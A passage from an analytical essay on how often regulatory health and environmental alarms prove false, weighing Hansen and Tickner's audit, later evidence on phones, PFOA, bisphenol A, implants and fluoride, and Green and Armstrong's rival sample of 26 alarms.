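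The seven cases of "too narrow a definition of risk" fit poorly with the definition of a false alarm. Several authors had argued that the halt to new nuclear plants in the United States after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was out of proportion to the danger for people living nearby. Hansen and Tickner reply that large accidents can happen, that radioactive waste is also a hazard, and that money had more to do with the halt than fear did. Companies had already deferred 122 of 191 planned plants by late 1975, more than three years before the accident. That is a good reason not to blame the halt on a false alarm, but the category is hard to defend as a general rule. The definition depends on whether an activity posed "the risk originally suspected", so a warning that second-hand smoke causes breast cancer does not become correct because the smoke causes lung cancer.

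Nitrites are an example of a trade-off between risks. They have preserved bacon and ham for centuries, partly by stopping the growth of the bacterium that causes botulism. In the 1970s scientists found that they can form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. American regulators considered a ban but rejected it because botulism might have returned. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture instead told bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which hinders the formation of nitrosamines. Within a year of the start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines. The warning was sound and the response cheap, so nitrites could equally have been classed as a real risk, although *Facts Versus Fears* lists them among its unfounded scares. A companion paper, *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss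 and Tickner, 2008), examined many more alleged trade-offs and concluded that these are no reasonable argument against precaution either.

### Swine flu, 1976

The best documented of the four accepted cases began in January 1976 at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Twelve soldiers fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one died after a forced march. Government laboratories found a flu virus resembling the 1918 virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that blood tests showed the new virus had spread among more than 200 recruits. David Sencer was then director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that proposed the vaccination programme. Nearly all the infections were mild, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by the head of the US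 infectious disease institute at the time.

The officials had several reasons to expect worse. People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus. New strains tended to appear in small numbers at the end of one flu season and spread widely in the next. Epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968 suggested an 11-year cycle, and another theory was that virulent strains came back after 60 or 70 years. Three dates are weak evidence for a cycle, but the other reasons were better, and for once there was time to make a vaccine before the next season. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs and had just finished that year's batch. They usually slaughtered the roosters at that point, and if they did, they could not start again for months.

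On 10 March the CDC's vaccine advisers recommended immunizing the population. One member proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Hansen and Tickner report that the advisers never properly discussed this in the formal meeting, though Sencer and a few others talked it over during a break and decided that distribution would take too long. Sencer argued in a memorandum to the health secretary that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford met a group of leading scientists, some of whom felt that he had already made up his mind, and announced the programme on 24 March. Congress voted $135 million.

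British researchers then infected six volunteers with the virus. Four developed minor symptoms, and the researchers concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. Tests on monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. Scientists on the programme knew of the British results, and Sencer later said that officials had reconsidered the programme three times, but it went ahead.

Manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government accepted liability for side effects, which delayed the first deliveries from July to October. The campaign then vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that often paralyses and sometimes kills, and six of the patients had died. Hansen and Tickner put the rate at one in 100,000 to 200,000 among vaccinated people and less than one in a million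 among the unvaccinated. Epidemiologists argued over whether the difference came from closer monitoring, but most came to think it was real. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

In *The Swine Flu Program*, testimony to Congress for its audit office, Ahart (1977) put federal spending at about $103 million by September 1977 and estimated that states and localities had spent another $24 million. By then, people who blamed the vaccine for their illnesses had filed claims for more than $1.5 billion. The government eventually faced over 4,100 lawsuits and paid $83 million in compensation. Hansen and Tickner think compensation and legal expenses together came to about $100 million. The official inquiry, Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), also described a harm that nobody put in dollars, "a progressive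 loss of credibility for public health authorities".

On these figures the programme cost about $225 million in total. The 1968 epidemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. On financial grounds alone, the programme was worthwhile if it had at least a 6% chance of preventing an epidemic of that size, or a 12% chance of preventing half of one. Nobody in March 1976 could have shown that the chance was lower. Hansen and Tickner therefore say that even with hindsight it is "not at all obvious" that the decision was wrong, though they count the case as a false positive.

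However, the calculation treats making the vaccine and giving it as one decision. Storing the vaccine would have cost almost as much, but would have spared people the nerve disease while officials waited for a second outbreak. A new health secretary dismissed Sencer in February 1977, but thirty years later Sencer still maintained that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake. Yet he and Millar conceded that the decision to start vaccinating based on the Fort Dix outbreak alone deserves "serious question and debate". Ahart recommended that officials who have to act on very little data decide in advance when to reconsider.

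### Saccharin, irradiated food and corn blight

Saccharin comes closest to what most people mean by a false alarm about a chemical. The sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 American regulators required a warning label. Scientists later found that it seems to act in rats by a mechanism that does not matter in humans, and regulators dropped the label. Hansen and Tickner consider the original decision reasonable because nobody in 1977 could have known that the rat results were misleading. They also see a benefit in the decision, because cheap saccharin had discouraged companies from developing other sweeteners.

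With food irradiation, the regulators' mistake was refusing to approve it. Radiation kills bacteria and insects in food and slows ripening. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it for canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew permission in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It approved no further uses until the early 1980s. In 1981 the World Health Organization declared food irradiated at moderate doses safe to eat, and other official committees agreed. The research behind this consensus was uneven. The FDA found that only five of the more than 400 animal studies it reviewed met the standards of 1980 and could support a finding of safety on their own.

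Hansen and Tickner accepted food irradiation as a false positive despite continuing dissent over compounds that form when fat is irradiated. They limited the case to consumers' health because they could not rule out risks to workers in irradiation plants or a greater danger of terrorism. They did the opposite with nuclear power, which they disqualified because of dangers other than the one under discussion. Their count of four false positives would have been three if they had judged irradiation as they judged nuclear power, and it might have been a few higher if they had judged the seven "too narrow" cases as they judged irradiation.

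The remaining case is southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease of maize. After it devastated the American crop in 1970, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in 1971. The blight returned, as the department had predicted, but it did far less damage, probably because the weather was different. Hansen and Tickner found too little written about the episode to work out its costs. It is an odd case to classify as an absent risk, because the disease was real and it returned. By the standard they applied to acid rain, it ought to count as a real risk that was overestimated.

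Two of the four cases are therefore forecasts of outbreaks that were small or never came. Only the other two, saccharin and irradiation, resemble most of the 88, which are claims that a product or substance does harm. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that the four have little in common.

### Cox's objection

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, answered the 2007 article in the same journal. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called the audit an "excellent idea" but objected that its authors had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm. He gave examples of what they had accepted as grounds for this verdict:

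- a company had contaminated its own product
- scientists knew of no level of exposure below which a substance was safe
- regulators had assumed the worst plausible case, and the audit treated the assumption as the true value
- regulators had assumed that children swallow contaminated soil, and the audit took this as evidence that the feared risks of dioxin were real
- studies had reported a statistical association, sometimes an ambiguous one, and the audit treated it as cause and effect.

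The first example probably refers to the benzene found in Perrier mineral water, and the one about soil to Times Beach, a Missouri town contaminated with dioxin. Both are among the 28 real risks. Cox argued that such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real. If so, that could also explain why the audit found so few false positives. Greiner repeats the criticism and adds that the true rate of false positives could be much higher. He also credits Cox with identifying 27 possible sources of false positive results in epidemiological studies.

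Hansen and colleagues published a three-page reply in the same issue, and the 2013 chapter answers the general charge of subjectivity. In it, Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases slightly differently. They say they made their method as open as possible so that others could repeat it, and that with so many cases they are confident in the main result. They do print the full list with a verdict on each case, and Hansen's 2004 master's thesis gives the detailed reasons. But the number of cases doesn't protect against the fault Cox alleged, because a criterion that leans towards calling risks real would skew the verdicts in the same direction however many cases it was applied to.

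Cox's objection weakens the count of four false positives less than it weakens the claim that about a third of the alleged false alarms were real dangers. Even if he is right about every doubtful case among the 28, most of these cases would move to the undecided group, because scientists can fail to demonstrate a risk without ruling it out with high confidence. The number of false positives would rise only where good evidence of safety already existed and the audit had overlooked or discounted it. Some of the 28 count as real dangers under any criteria, including damage to the ozone layer, global warming, radon in houses, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. Times Beach and the benzene in Perrier are easier to dispute.

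### Are false alarms "few and far between"?

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", or missed hazards. They compare their four cases with the histories in *Late lessons*, but the two sets were selected very differently. Hansen and Tickner counted an alleged false positive only if it passed tests of government action and scientific confidence, and they excluded cases that were undecided or involved a trade-off. *Late lessons* selected its missed hazards directly, mostly from well-known disasters. Nobody has applied the same tests to 88 hazards that campaigners accuse governments of neglecting. Many of those would presumably be excluded too, because they were undecided or had in fact been regulated.

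The audit also can't show how often regulation was needless, because it counts neither the measures that regulators took nor the real hazards they faced, including those they controlled in time. The four mistakes would be 1% of 400 measures, or 10% of 40. The audit does show that about 5% of the accusations of needless regulation meet a strict definition. This figure is a little unfair to the accusers, who often meant any unfounded scare, whether or not a government had acted on it.

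Four is also a minimum count of false alarms, partly because regulation affects which hazards get studied. Hansen and Tickner note that action in all four cases prompted a great deal of new research, and that saccharin and irradiation are often said to be among the most tested hazards ever. They present this as a benefit of precaution, but it may also explain why these cases could be confirmed. When a government bans a minor product that has a ready substitute, as with Red Dye No. 2, few people have a reason to pay for the studies that might clear it. Without those studies, nobody can say with high confidence that the alarm was false, and the case stays undecided. Missed hazards can also go uncounted if nobody traces an illness to its cause. Nobody knows how many cases of either kind are uncounted, so the two gaps can't be assumed to cancel out.

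The way the cases were nominated supports Hansen and Tickner. Most of the 88 came from critics of regulation, who had good reason to put forward their best examples. If well-documented cases of needless regulation were plentiful, these critics should have been able to produce more than four. Of the 28 scares from *Facts Versus Fears*, the audit accepted two as false alarms and judged six to be real dangers. Even a reader who distrusts the audit's criteria has to explain why people looking for false alarms nominated the ozone layer and PCBs. Hansen and Tickner suspect this is partly because some industries and think tanks deliberately dispute any risk that threatens a product, whether or not the risk is real. That could explain the poor entries on the lists, but it doesn't show how many good examples exist.

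The critics' lists did not come from a full search, however. Popular books collect scares that readers remember, so they would leave out an unnecessary limit on an obscure solvent. The audit also rejected five of the 28 scares from *Facts Versus Fears* because no government had acted on them, regardless of whether the warnings were right. The nominations are therefore good evidence that famous, proven cases of needless regulation are rare, but weak evidence about ordinary official decisions.

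Hansen and Tickner add that false positives tend to do less harm, because governments can quickly notice and reverse them. Their own cases give this mixed support. The swine flu and corn blight cases were over within a season, but about 15 years passed between the withdrawal of permission for irradiated bacon and the approval of irradiated spices. They play down the harm from that delay, arguing that cleaner factories could also prevent food poisoning. Yet they cite an American estimate that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year, and some of those savings would presumably come from preventing illness.

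Their explanation for why false positives are rare raises another problem for the conclusion about the precautionary principle. They suggest that regulators have mostly tried to avoid acting against harmless things, and that courts, cost-benefit rules and slow procedures, especially in the United States, hold back all but the best-supported measures. If so, the four cases are errors by governments that usually waited for strong evidence, so they can't show how many more such errors governments would make if they acted on weaker evidence.

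## How the verdicts change with definitions and later evidence

Hansen and Tickner's total of four false alarms depends on the definition they chose and on the evidence they had in 2007 and 2013. Applying a different definition to the same 88 cases can give a different share of false alarms. The evidence has changed too, because scientists have since studied several of the disputed hazards much more thoroughly.

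### Four ways to count the same cases

| Cases counted as false alarms | Cases they are compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| the 4 accepted ones | all 88 | 4/88 = 4.5% |
| the 4 accepted ones | those 4 and the 28 real risks | 4/32 = 12.5% |
| the 4, plus all 11 unregulated alarms | those 15 and the 28 real risks | 15/43 = 35% |
| the 4, the 11, and all 32 undecided cases | those 47 and the 28 real risks | 47/75 = 63% |

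The 4.5% figure includes the undecided cases in the total, which in effect counts them all as real hazards. The 12.5% figure uses only the cases that Hansen and Tickner judged to be either real or false, so it is a fairer summary of their verdicts. It only approximates the share of false alarms among regulated hazards, because Hansen and Tickner required a government measure before calling a case a false positive but not before calling one a real risk. If governments had regulated only 20 of the 28 real risks, the share would be 4 in 24, or 17%.

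The 35% figure suits readers who want to know whether a warning was right, regardless of what governments did about it. It includes the scares about the MMR vaccine and about coffee and pancreatic cancer. But it is an upper bound, because an unregulated alarm may still have been about a real hazard. One of the 11 unregulated alarms concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device whose manufacturer went bankrupt in the 1980s after thousands of women claimed that the device had injured them. If three of the 11 alarms were about real harm, the share would fall to 12 in 43, or 28%.

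The 63% figure is also an upper bound, since it assumes that every undecided case will prove harmless. If they all proved dangerous, the share would be 15 in 75, or 20%. The undecided cases affect the result more than any other group. If Cox is right that some of the 28 "real" risks had little evidence behind them, all but the first figure would rise. None of the four figures applies to warnings in general.

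### Mobile phones

When Hansen and Tickner left the case of mobile phones undecided, researchers had little data on long-term use and had not completed a study of children. They have since filled much of this gap. Karipidis (2024) led a review for the World Health Organization (WHO) that covered 63 articles and people from 22 countries. Phone users were 1.01 times as likely as other people to develop glioma, a type of brain cancer (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.13), so the data are consistent with anything from an 11% lower risk to a 13% higher one. The results were similar for two other tumours of the head, meningioma and acoustic neuroma.

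The WHO commissioned 13 reviews of this kind, on subjects from fertility to memory. *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization’s programme* (Elwood and Karipidis, 2026) summarizes them along with the main studies. A study in 14 countries compared 899 young people who had brain tumours with 1,910 who had appendicitis, and found no added risk from phones. An earlier study of adults in 13 countries found no overall increase in risk, but a small one among those who had spent the most time on calls. Studies like these ask people who already have a tumour how much they used to phone, and someone looking for a cause may overestimate it. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording phone use first and waiting to see who falls ill. *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields* (Pappas) reports that one such study followed more than 250,000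 people and found no increase in brain cancer.

National statistics are consistent with this. If mobile phones caused many brain tumours, tumour rates should have risen after almost everyone bought a phone. In the United States, *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use* found that rates of most types stayed stable between 2000 and 2021, including in the parts of the head that absorb the most radiation. Rates of benign tumours rose slightly, which the researchers attributed to more frequent scans.

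The main evidence on the other side comes from rats. The WHO's review of animal experiments, *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*, expressed high certainty that radio waves had caused gliomas and tumours of the heart's nerve tissue in male rats. Critics replied that the reviewers had emphasized isolated positive results and been too generous to two flawed studies. The reviewers themselves warned that nobody knows how the radiation would cause cancer, so it is hard to work out what human dose would correspond to the dose in a rat.

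Elwood and Karipidis are not neutral, since both worked on the review of human cancers. Karipidis also belongs to the international commission that sets exposure guidelines, and critics of the WHO project have complained that its review teams overlapped with that commission. But several independent kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, so the verdict on brain tumours should move from undecided towards false alarm.

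Official bodies have not settled whether radio waves are harmful. In 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, classed them as "possibly carcinogenic", and that classification still stands. The German government's Competence Centre for Electromagnetic Fields (KEMF) (2026) reports that IARC plans to reassess them by 2029. The WHO has yet to publish its own overall assessment. In September 2026 the US health department, HHS (2026), asked the public for evidence on wireless radiation. Pappas reports that it also asked for stories from people who believe their devices have harmed them, but such stories are unlikely to settle the question.

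Even if all these bodies cleared phones, Hansen and Tickner might not count the case as a regulatory false positive, because they don't define advice to be careful as a measure, and that is what many health agencies issued. Phones could move from the undecided cases to the unregulated alarms, and the strict count would stay at four.

### PFOA and bisphenol A

The 2004 edition of *Facts Versus Fears* included the fear that Teflon harms people's health, which Hansen and Tickner judged undecided. Much of the concern was about PFOA, a long-lasting chemical that manufacturers used to make Teflon. In November 2023 an IARC panel classed PFOA as carcinogenic to humans, the agency's highest category. The panel relied on tumours in animals and on strong evidence that PFOA acts like a carcinogen in the bodies of people exposed to it (IARC 2025). The evidence from human cancers of the kidney and testis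 was only "limited", meaning that there may be a link but researchers can't rule out other explanations.

*Understanding IARC's PFOA and PFOS carcinogenicity assessments* (2024), a commentary, disputed this, arguing that the panel had overstated the evidence and that studies of people showed weak and inconsistent links. IARC judges whether a substance can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes at the doses people receive. A factory worker or someone with polluted drinking water may therefore have good reason to worry about PFOA, while someone with a non-stick pan may not. The case for treating the chemical as a real risk has grown stronger, but the case against the pans has not clearly changed.

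Hansen and Tickner also left bisphenol A undecided, listing it as "the baby bottle scare". Manufacturers use it in hard plastics and in the linings of food cans, and small amounts get into food. In their 2013 chapter, they mentioned that some scientists considered precautionary limits on it a possible case of over-regulation. The European Union had already banned it from baby bottles in 2011 (Euronews, 2024).

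European regulators then came to see bisphenol A as much more dangerous. In 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) set a temporary limit for safe lifelong intake of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. In 2023 it cut the limit to 0.2 nanograms, a 20,000-fold reduction. EFSA's *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health* estimated that people were consuming 100 to 1,000 times the new limit, a concern for every age group. In December 2024 the European Commission banned bisphenol A from materials that touch food.

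Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment disagreed with the new limit, as the trade publication Packaging Law reported in *EFSA Significantly Lowers Tolerable Daily Intake of BPA; BfR Disagrees*. Hansen and Tickner usually left a case undecided when official reviews conflicted, so under their rule this one might stay undecided. Still, the case has moved towards real risk, and calling the baby bottle ban needless would be much harder to defend now than in 2013. The 20,000-fold cut also shows how far an expert body's opinion can shift in eight years, and a later review could shift it back.

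### Breast implants

In 1992 the FDA announced a moratorium on silicone breast implants. Women had reported joint pain and other illnesses, and some doctors suspected that leaking silicone was causing connective tissue diseases. Manufacturers had too little long-term data to settle the question. The FDA lifted the moratorium on cosmetic use in 2006, according to UCLA Health's *Women should be aware of ongoing maintenance requirements for silicone breast implants*. Critics of regulation called the affair a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner classified it as undecided.

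The original suspicion has gained little support. In a later statement, the FDA said there was not enough information to show a link between silicone implants and connective tissue disease, breast cancer or reproductive problems. This is weaker than saying there is no link. The agency still receives and monitors reports of fatigue, joint pain and "brain fog".

Meanwhile, doctors found a different danger. *Breast Implant–Associated Anaplastic Large Cell Lymphoma* (2020), an article for family doctors, reports that in 2011 the FDA noticed a possible connection between implants and a rare cancer of the immune system but knew of too few cases to tell which women were most at risk. In 2016 the WHO recognized the disease as a lymphoma that can follow implants. The risk depends on the implant's surface, and textured implants are the main concern. FORCE, an American charity for people with inherited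 cancer risks, cites a 2026 review in which estimates of the risk varied widely and US cases appeared to peak around 2020.

Whether the 1992 alarm was false therefore depends on what it was about. Under Hansen and Tickner's definition, the case has moved towards false positive, though the lymphoma would also fit their category of "too narrow a definition of risk". The definition seems the better guide, as with second-hand smoke and breast cancer. The people who warned about connective tissue disease did not predict a lymphoma, and a moratorium based on what was inside the implant was poorly suited to a danger that depends on its surface. But the moratorium did keep many women from having implants of any kind while nobody knew about the lymphoma, so it may have prevented some cases by luck.

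### Fluoridated water

Many American towns add fluoride to drinking water to prevent tooth decay. *Facts Versus Fears* listed the fear of fluoridated water as unfounded, and Hansen and Tickner later recorded it as an unregulated alarm, alongside fears about the MMR vaccine and coffee. Whether fluoridation is harmful is less settled now than it seemed then.

The newer concern is that fluoride may harm children's brains. In August 2024 the US National Toxicology Program reported that fluoride at more than twice the recommended level is "consistently associated" with lower IQ, according to *ADA calls for EPA to appeal on fluoride* in the American Dental Association's ADA News. The association objected that the report relied on only 19 studies. A federal judge then ordered the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate fluoridation. The program had called for more research on the lower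 levels usual in American water, but the judge thought the margin of safety was too small, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* explains. An appeals court threw out the order in May 2026 because of how the judge had run the case. The court did not consider the science, according to E&E News' *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA*.

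Research on fluoride at ordinary levels is mostly reassuring. *Tracking 10,317 members of Wisconsin's high school class of 1957* (Brown, 2026) describes a study that followed people to the age of 80. Those who grew up with fluoridated water did no worse on IQ tests at 16, once the researchers had allowed for family background, and their thinking was no weaker later in life. The Campaign for Dental Health's *Appellate Court Rules in Favor of the EPA in Fluoride Matter* cites another American study, of nearly 27,000 people, in which children who drank water with the recommended amount of fluoride did slightly better at secondary school. The campaign promotes fluoridation, so it is likely to choose favourable studies.

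A recent study of more than 2,500 American children, however, linked higher fluoride in their mothers' tap water during pregnancy to lower scores on tests of fluid cognition, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, especially in children under seven. HealthDay's *Study Raises New Questions About Fluoride Exposure During Pregnancy* reports this as an association, so something else about the families or where they lived could explain it. The Wisconsin study can't rule out an effect of exposure during pregnancy, because the class of 1957 was born around 1939, before any American city had added fluoride to its water.

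The EPA has brought forward a review of fluoride that was not due until 2030. EPA's *Fluoride in Drinking Water* (2026) says the review will focus on children's brains and teeth. The agency's current limit is 4.0 milligrams per litre, nearly six times the recommended 0.7, so a water supply can legally contain fluoride at levels that the National Toxicology Program associated with lower IQ. High natural fluoride may be a hazard even if the fluoride that towns add is harmless. For now, the scare about fluoridation is undecided, probably leaning towards a false alarm.

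### Two real risks that look weaker

Later evidence has also weakened some of the 28 cases that Hansen and Tickner called real. One is monosodium glutamate (MSG), a flavouring that some people blame for headaches and other symptoms. Researchers have not reliably produced these symptoms in trials where volunteers did not know whether they had eaten MSG, and the FDA regards it as generally safe.

Another is homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood that Hansen and Tickner listed as a cause of hardened arteries. People with high levels do have more heart disease. B vitamins lower homocysteine, so they should prevent some heart attacks if homocysteine causes them, but large trials have found little or no such benefit. Homocysteine may be a sign of heart disease, or of something that leads to it, rather than a cause. Cox accused the audit of this kind of error, treating a statistical association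 as cause and effect, though most of the large trials were still under way or very recent when the 2007 article appeared.

Neither MSG nor homocysteine is a clear false alarm. MSG may still affect a few sensitive people, and nobody had banned homocysteine, which the body produces naturally. But both now look more like undecided cases than established dangers.

### Why harm is quicker to confirm than to rule out

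One good line of evidence can be enough to establish a hazard, but not to rule one out. IARC put PFOA in its top category because of animal tests and biological changes in exposed people, although the evidence from human cancers was still limited. For phones, reassuring studies of people were not enough to dismiss the results in rats. Healthy rats would not have settled the question either, because critics could fairly have said that results in rats may not apply to people.

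It is also statistically easier to show harm than to show its absence. Researchers can show harm by finding one effect in one group of people at one dose. To show that there is no harm, they have to look for every plausible effect in every group, and even then they can only say how large an effect they would have noticed. According to Elwood and Karipidis, New Zealand's cancer figures can rule out a 15% increase in glioma among phone users, even if the tumours take 20 years to appear. That is a strong result, but the same 15% would arise if the heaviest-using tenth of the population ran 2.5 times the normal risk while everyone else's risk stayed normal (a tenth of the people times an extra risk of 150%). If the risk to that tenth merely doubled, the national total would rise by 10%, which could go undetected.

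The delay between exposure and disease makes this worse. Almost everyone in New Zealand had a mobile phone by 2006, so any cancers that phones cause after 20 years should be appearing about now. If the delay is about 40 years, as it is for mesothelioma, they would not appear until the 2040s.

The way experts grade evidence can also make it harder to call a warning a false alarm. On the scale used for the WHO's reviews, only experiments in which researchers control the exposure can earn "high" confidence. Nobody can assign people at random to use a phone for 30 years, so the finding on brain cancer received "moderate" confidence, the highest grade it could get. Hansen and Tickner adopted a different scale, on which high confidence begins at 67%, and a reader might well be more than 67% sure that phones are safe. But auditors who required "high" confidence on the WHO reviews' scale could never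 conclude that phones are safe.

Any audit at a fixed date will undercount false alarms to some degree if it takes longer to show that a suspected hazard is harmless than to confirm that it is real. Suppose that 50 of 100 suspected hazards are real and 50 are harmless, and that in ten years scientists confirm half of the real ones but clear only a tenth of the harmless ones. An audit would then find 25 confirmed hazards, 5 proven false alarms and 70 undecided cases. Only 17% of the settled cases would be false alarms, although half of all the suspected hazards were harmless. Of the 70 undecided cases, 45 would be harmless.

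The swine flu and corn blight warnings were exceptions, because they were forecasts for a particular season and everyone could soon see how they had turned out. Warnings about slow harms from a product seldom have a date attached. This difference probably helps explain why those two forecasts are among Hansen and Tickner's four false positives.

Real hazards can also take a long time to confirm. The lymphoma came to the FDA's attention 19 years after the moratorium on implants, and the undecided cases in the audit included mad cow disease and its human form. IARC has added 24 agents to its list of known human carcinogens since a full review of the list in 2008–2009 (IARC, 2026). These additions show that an agent can be found harmful long after people first suspected it, but they don't show how often suspicions prove right, because IARC chooses which agents to examine. The 32 undecided cases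 therefore can't be assumed to be false alarms.

The cases followed here suggest how much the updates can change the false-alarm rate. A critic of regulation could count phones, implants, MSG and homocysteine as false alarms, but would have to accept PFOA and bisphenol A as real risks. That makes 8 false alarms among 36 settled cases, or 22%, up from 12.5%. A defender of the audit could accept the two new real risks, leave MSG and homocysteine where they were, and exclude phones because governments mostly gave advice and implants because they turned out to cause a different disease. That makes 4 false alarms among 34 settled cases, or 12%. These cases are well known and have recent reviews, so they may not be typical of the other 28 undecided cases. Many of those, like Red Dye No. 2, may never be settled.

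## Two other samples of past alarms, with opposite results

Hansen and Tickner started from cases that somebody had already called false alarms. Two other reviews covered past alarms more generally, with almost opposite results. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, examined 26 alarms and judged all of them wrong. Allan Mazur, an engineer and sociologist, examined 31 health warnings and judged 18 of them right. The two samples partly overlap, as both include DDT and fluoridated water. Most of the gap comes from how the reviewers found their cases and what they counted as true.

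### Twenty-six alarms and no true ones

Green and Armstrong used a method called structured analogies to forecast how the alarm over global warming would end. Researchers using this method ask experts to name past situations that resemble the present one, and discard any that don't fit a stated definition or whose outcome is unknown. They code the rest on a fixed set of questions, then derive a forecast from the codes by a rule they chose in advance. The rule is meant to stop a forecaster from picking whichever precedent suits the argument. Green and Armstrong (2014), in *Forecasting global climate change*, report that the method gave much more accurate forecasts than experts' unaided judgement in earlier tests. Those tests concerned conflicts between people, such as a pressure group occupying a public building to demand public money, and an international crisis over access to water.

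Green (2011), in *The Global Warming Alarm*, an unpublished manuscript, gives the results of the search. The literature and the experts together supplied 71 candidates, and 26 of them met three criteria:

- the alarm rested on forecasts of a human catastrophe arising from what people do to the physical environment
- experts, politicians and the media endorsed it
- calls for strong action accompanied it.

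The earliest of the 26 alarms is Malthus's 1798 prediction that population would outgrow the food supply, and the latest is the fear, dated to 2008, that mobile phone masts cause cancer. Others include fears about a timber shortage in 1865, soil erosion in the 1930s, supersonic airliners, listeria in cheese, and dioxin in Belgian chickens.

Green and Armstrong coded each alarm separately and then reported a joint result. *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (Armstrong, Green and Soon, 2011), which began as testimony to a US congressional committee, sets out the questions.

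| Question | Codes |
|---|---|
| How did people make the forecast? | type of method |
| Did the proposed action involve substantive government intervention? | yes or no |
| How accurate was the forecast? | −1 wrong direction; 0 no effect or a minor one; +1 accurate |
| Did substantive government intervention take place? | yes or no |
| What was the net benefit of the policies so far? | −1 to +1 |
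| Did the policies last? | 0 reversed; 1 little or no change; 2 strengthened |

None of the 26 forecasts earned a +1 for accuracy. People had called for government intervention in 25 cases, and governments intervened in 23. Green and Armstrong judged that none of the 23 interventions had worked and that 20 had done harm. From this they predicted that the alarm over global warming would also fade, after governments had done damage in response. Armstrong and colleagues recommended that the US government stop funding climate research.

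The totals of 26, 23 and 20 are the same in the manuscript, the testimony and the 2014 chapter, but other details vary. The testimony uses a scale from −1 to +1 for the results of policy, whereas another version used four categories: harmful, ineffective, uncertain and effective. A reader of that version complained that only one of the four was favourable. According to the testimony, none of the forecasts was correct. But in the abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Hockey Schtick's blog post *Paper* (2010), Green and Armstrong say that the predicted harms "either did not occur or were minor". By that wording, some of the 26 dangers were real but small.

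The accuracy scale has no obvious category for a serious danger that somebody exaggerated. If an official forecasts 30,000 deaths a year and 5,000 people die, the forecast was not accurate, but the effect was neither minor nor in the wrong direction. A coder must either call the forecast right or call it as wrong as a forecast of something that never happened.

### Reasons to doubt the list

Green and Armstrong published a short reason for each of their 26 verdicts, and many of the verdicts are sound. For example, Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s did not come true. The ice age that some scientists predicted around 1970 did not arrive. Autism cases kept rising after manufacturers removed a mercury-based preservative from childhood vaccines.

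Other verdicts are much harder to defend. Green and Armstrong say there is no scientific evidence that the lead in vehicle exhaust did any harm in practice, but the European Environment Agency's second volume counts leaded petrol among its missed hazards. On asbestos, they accept that people who worked with some kinds of it for long periods had higher rates of lung cancer, and object only to forecasts for the general public. But some of the South African patients with mesothelioma had never worked with asbestos and had only played on waste dumps as children. Their judgement that no intervention did any good must also cover the bans on asbestos and on CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, because their notes record both bans.

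The way they assembled the list is another reason for caution. Armstrong and colleagues write that they had already concluded that the warming alarm came from an "anti-scientific political movement" when they turned to analogies. They tried to avoid a one-sided search by approaching researchers who took global warming seriously and by inviting anyone to propose more cases or send in different codes. However, they asked for past "alarms", a word that may bring to mind unfounded fears more readily than real dangers. Their case histories also draw partly on hostile accounts. For DDT, the only history included in full in the testimony, one of the two sources they cite is an article called "DDT: A case study in scientific fraud".

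In the 2010 abstract, they argued that their findings didn't seem to depend on which analogies they included. This is true but proves little, because removing cases from a list can't change the result when every case has the same verdict. A useful test would be to code the 45 rejected candidates and see whether they were also false alarms.

The 26 cases are not independent of one another either. Three are predictions that population growth would cause famine, made by Malthus, Ehrlich and the computer modellers who studied the limits to growth for the Club of Rome. Two concern the ozone layer, two mercury and two electromagnetic fields. The list also includes eugenics, although the fear that "inferior" people would have too many children was not about damage to the physical environment.

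Green and Armstrong explain the failures by noting that none of the alarms came from scientific forecasting procedures, meaning methods that follow published principles Armstrong had helped to compile. Their list can't support this explanation because it contains no warnings that used such procedures, or even any that proved right, to compare with the failures. Their method, structured analogies, had done well at predicting what people in a conflict would do. Past alarms may therefore be a fair guide to how a political campaign develops, but not to whether the hazard is real, since whether radon causes lung cancer does not depend on how earlier campaigns ended.

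### Gelman's check of two cases

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, came across the project in 2013 and liked its general approach. He describes in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* how he tested it by looking up the two cases he knew something about. One was the fear that electrical wiring causes cancer, which he had followed since attending a conference on it in the late 1980s. The other was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, which he and a colleague, Phil Price, had studied in a large project in the 1990s.

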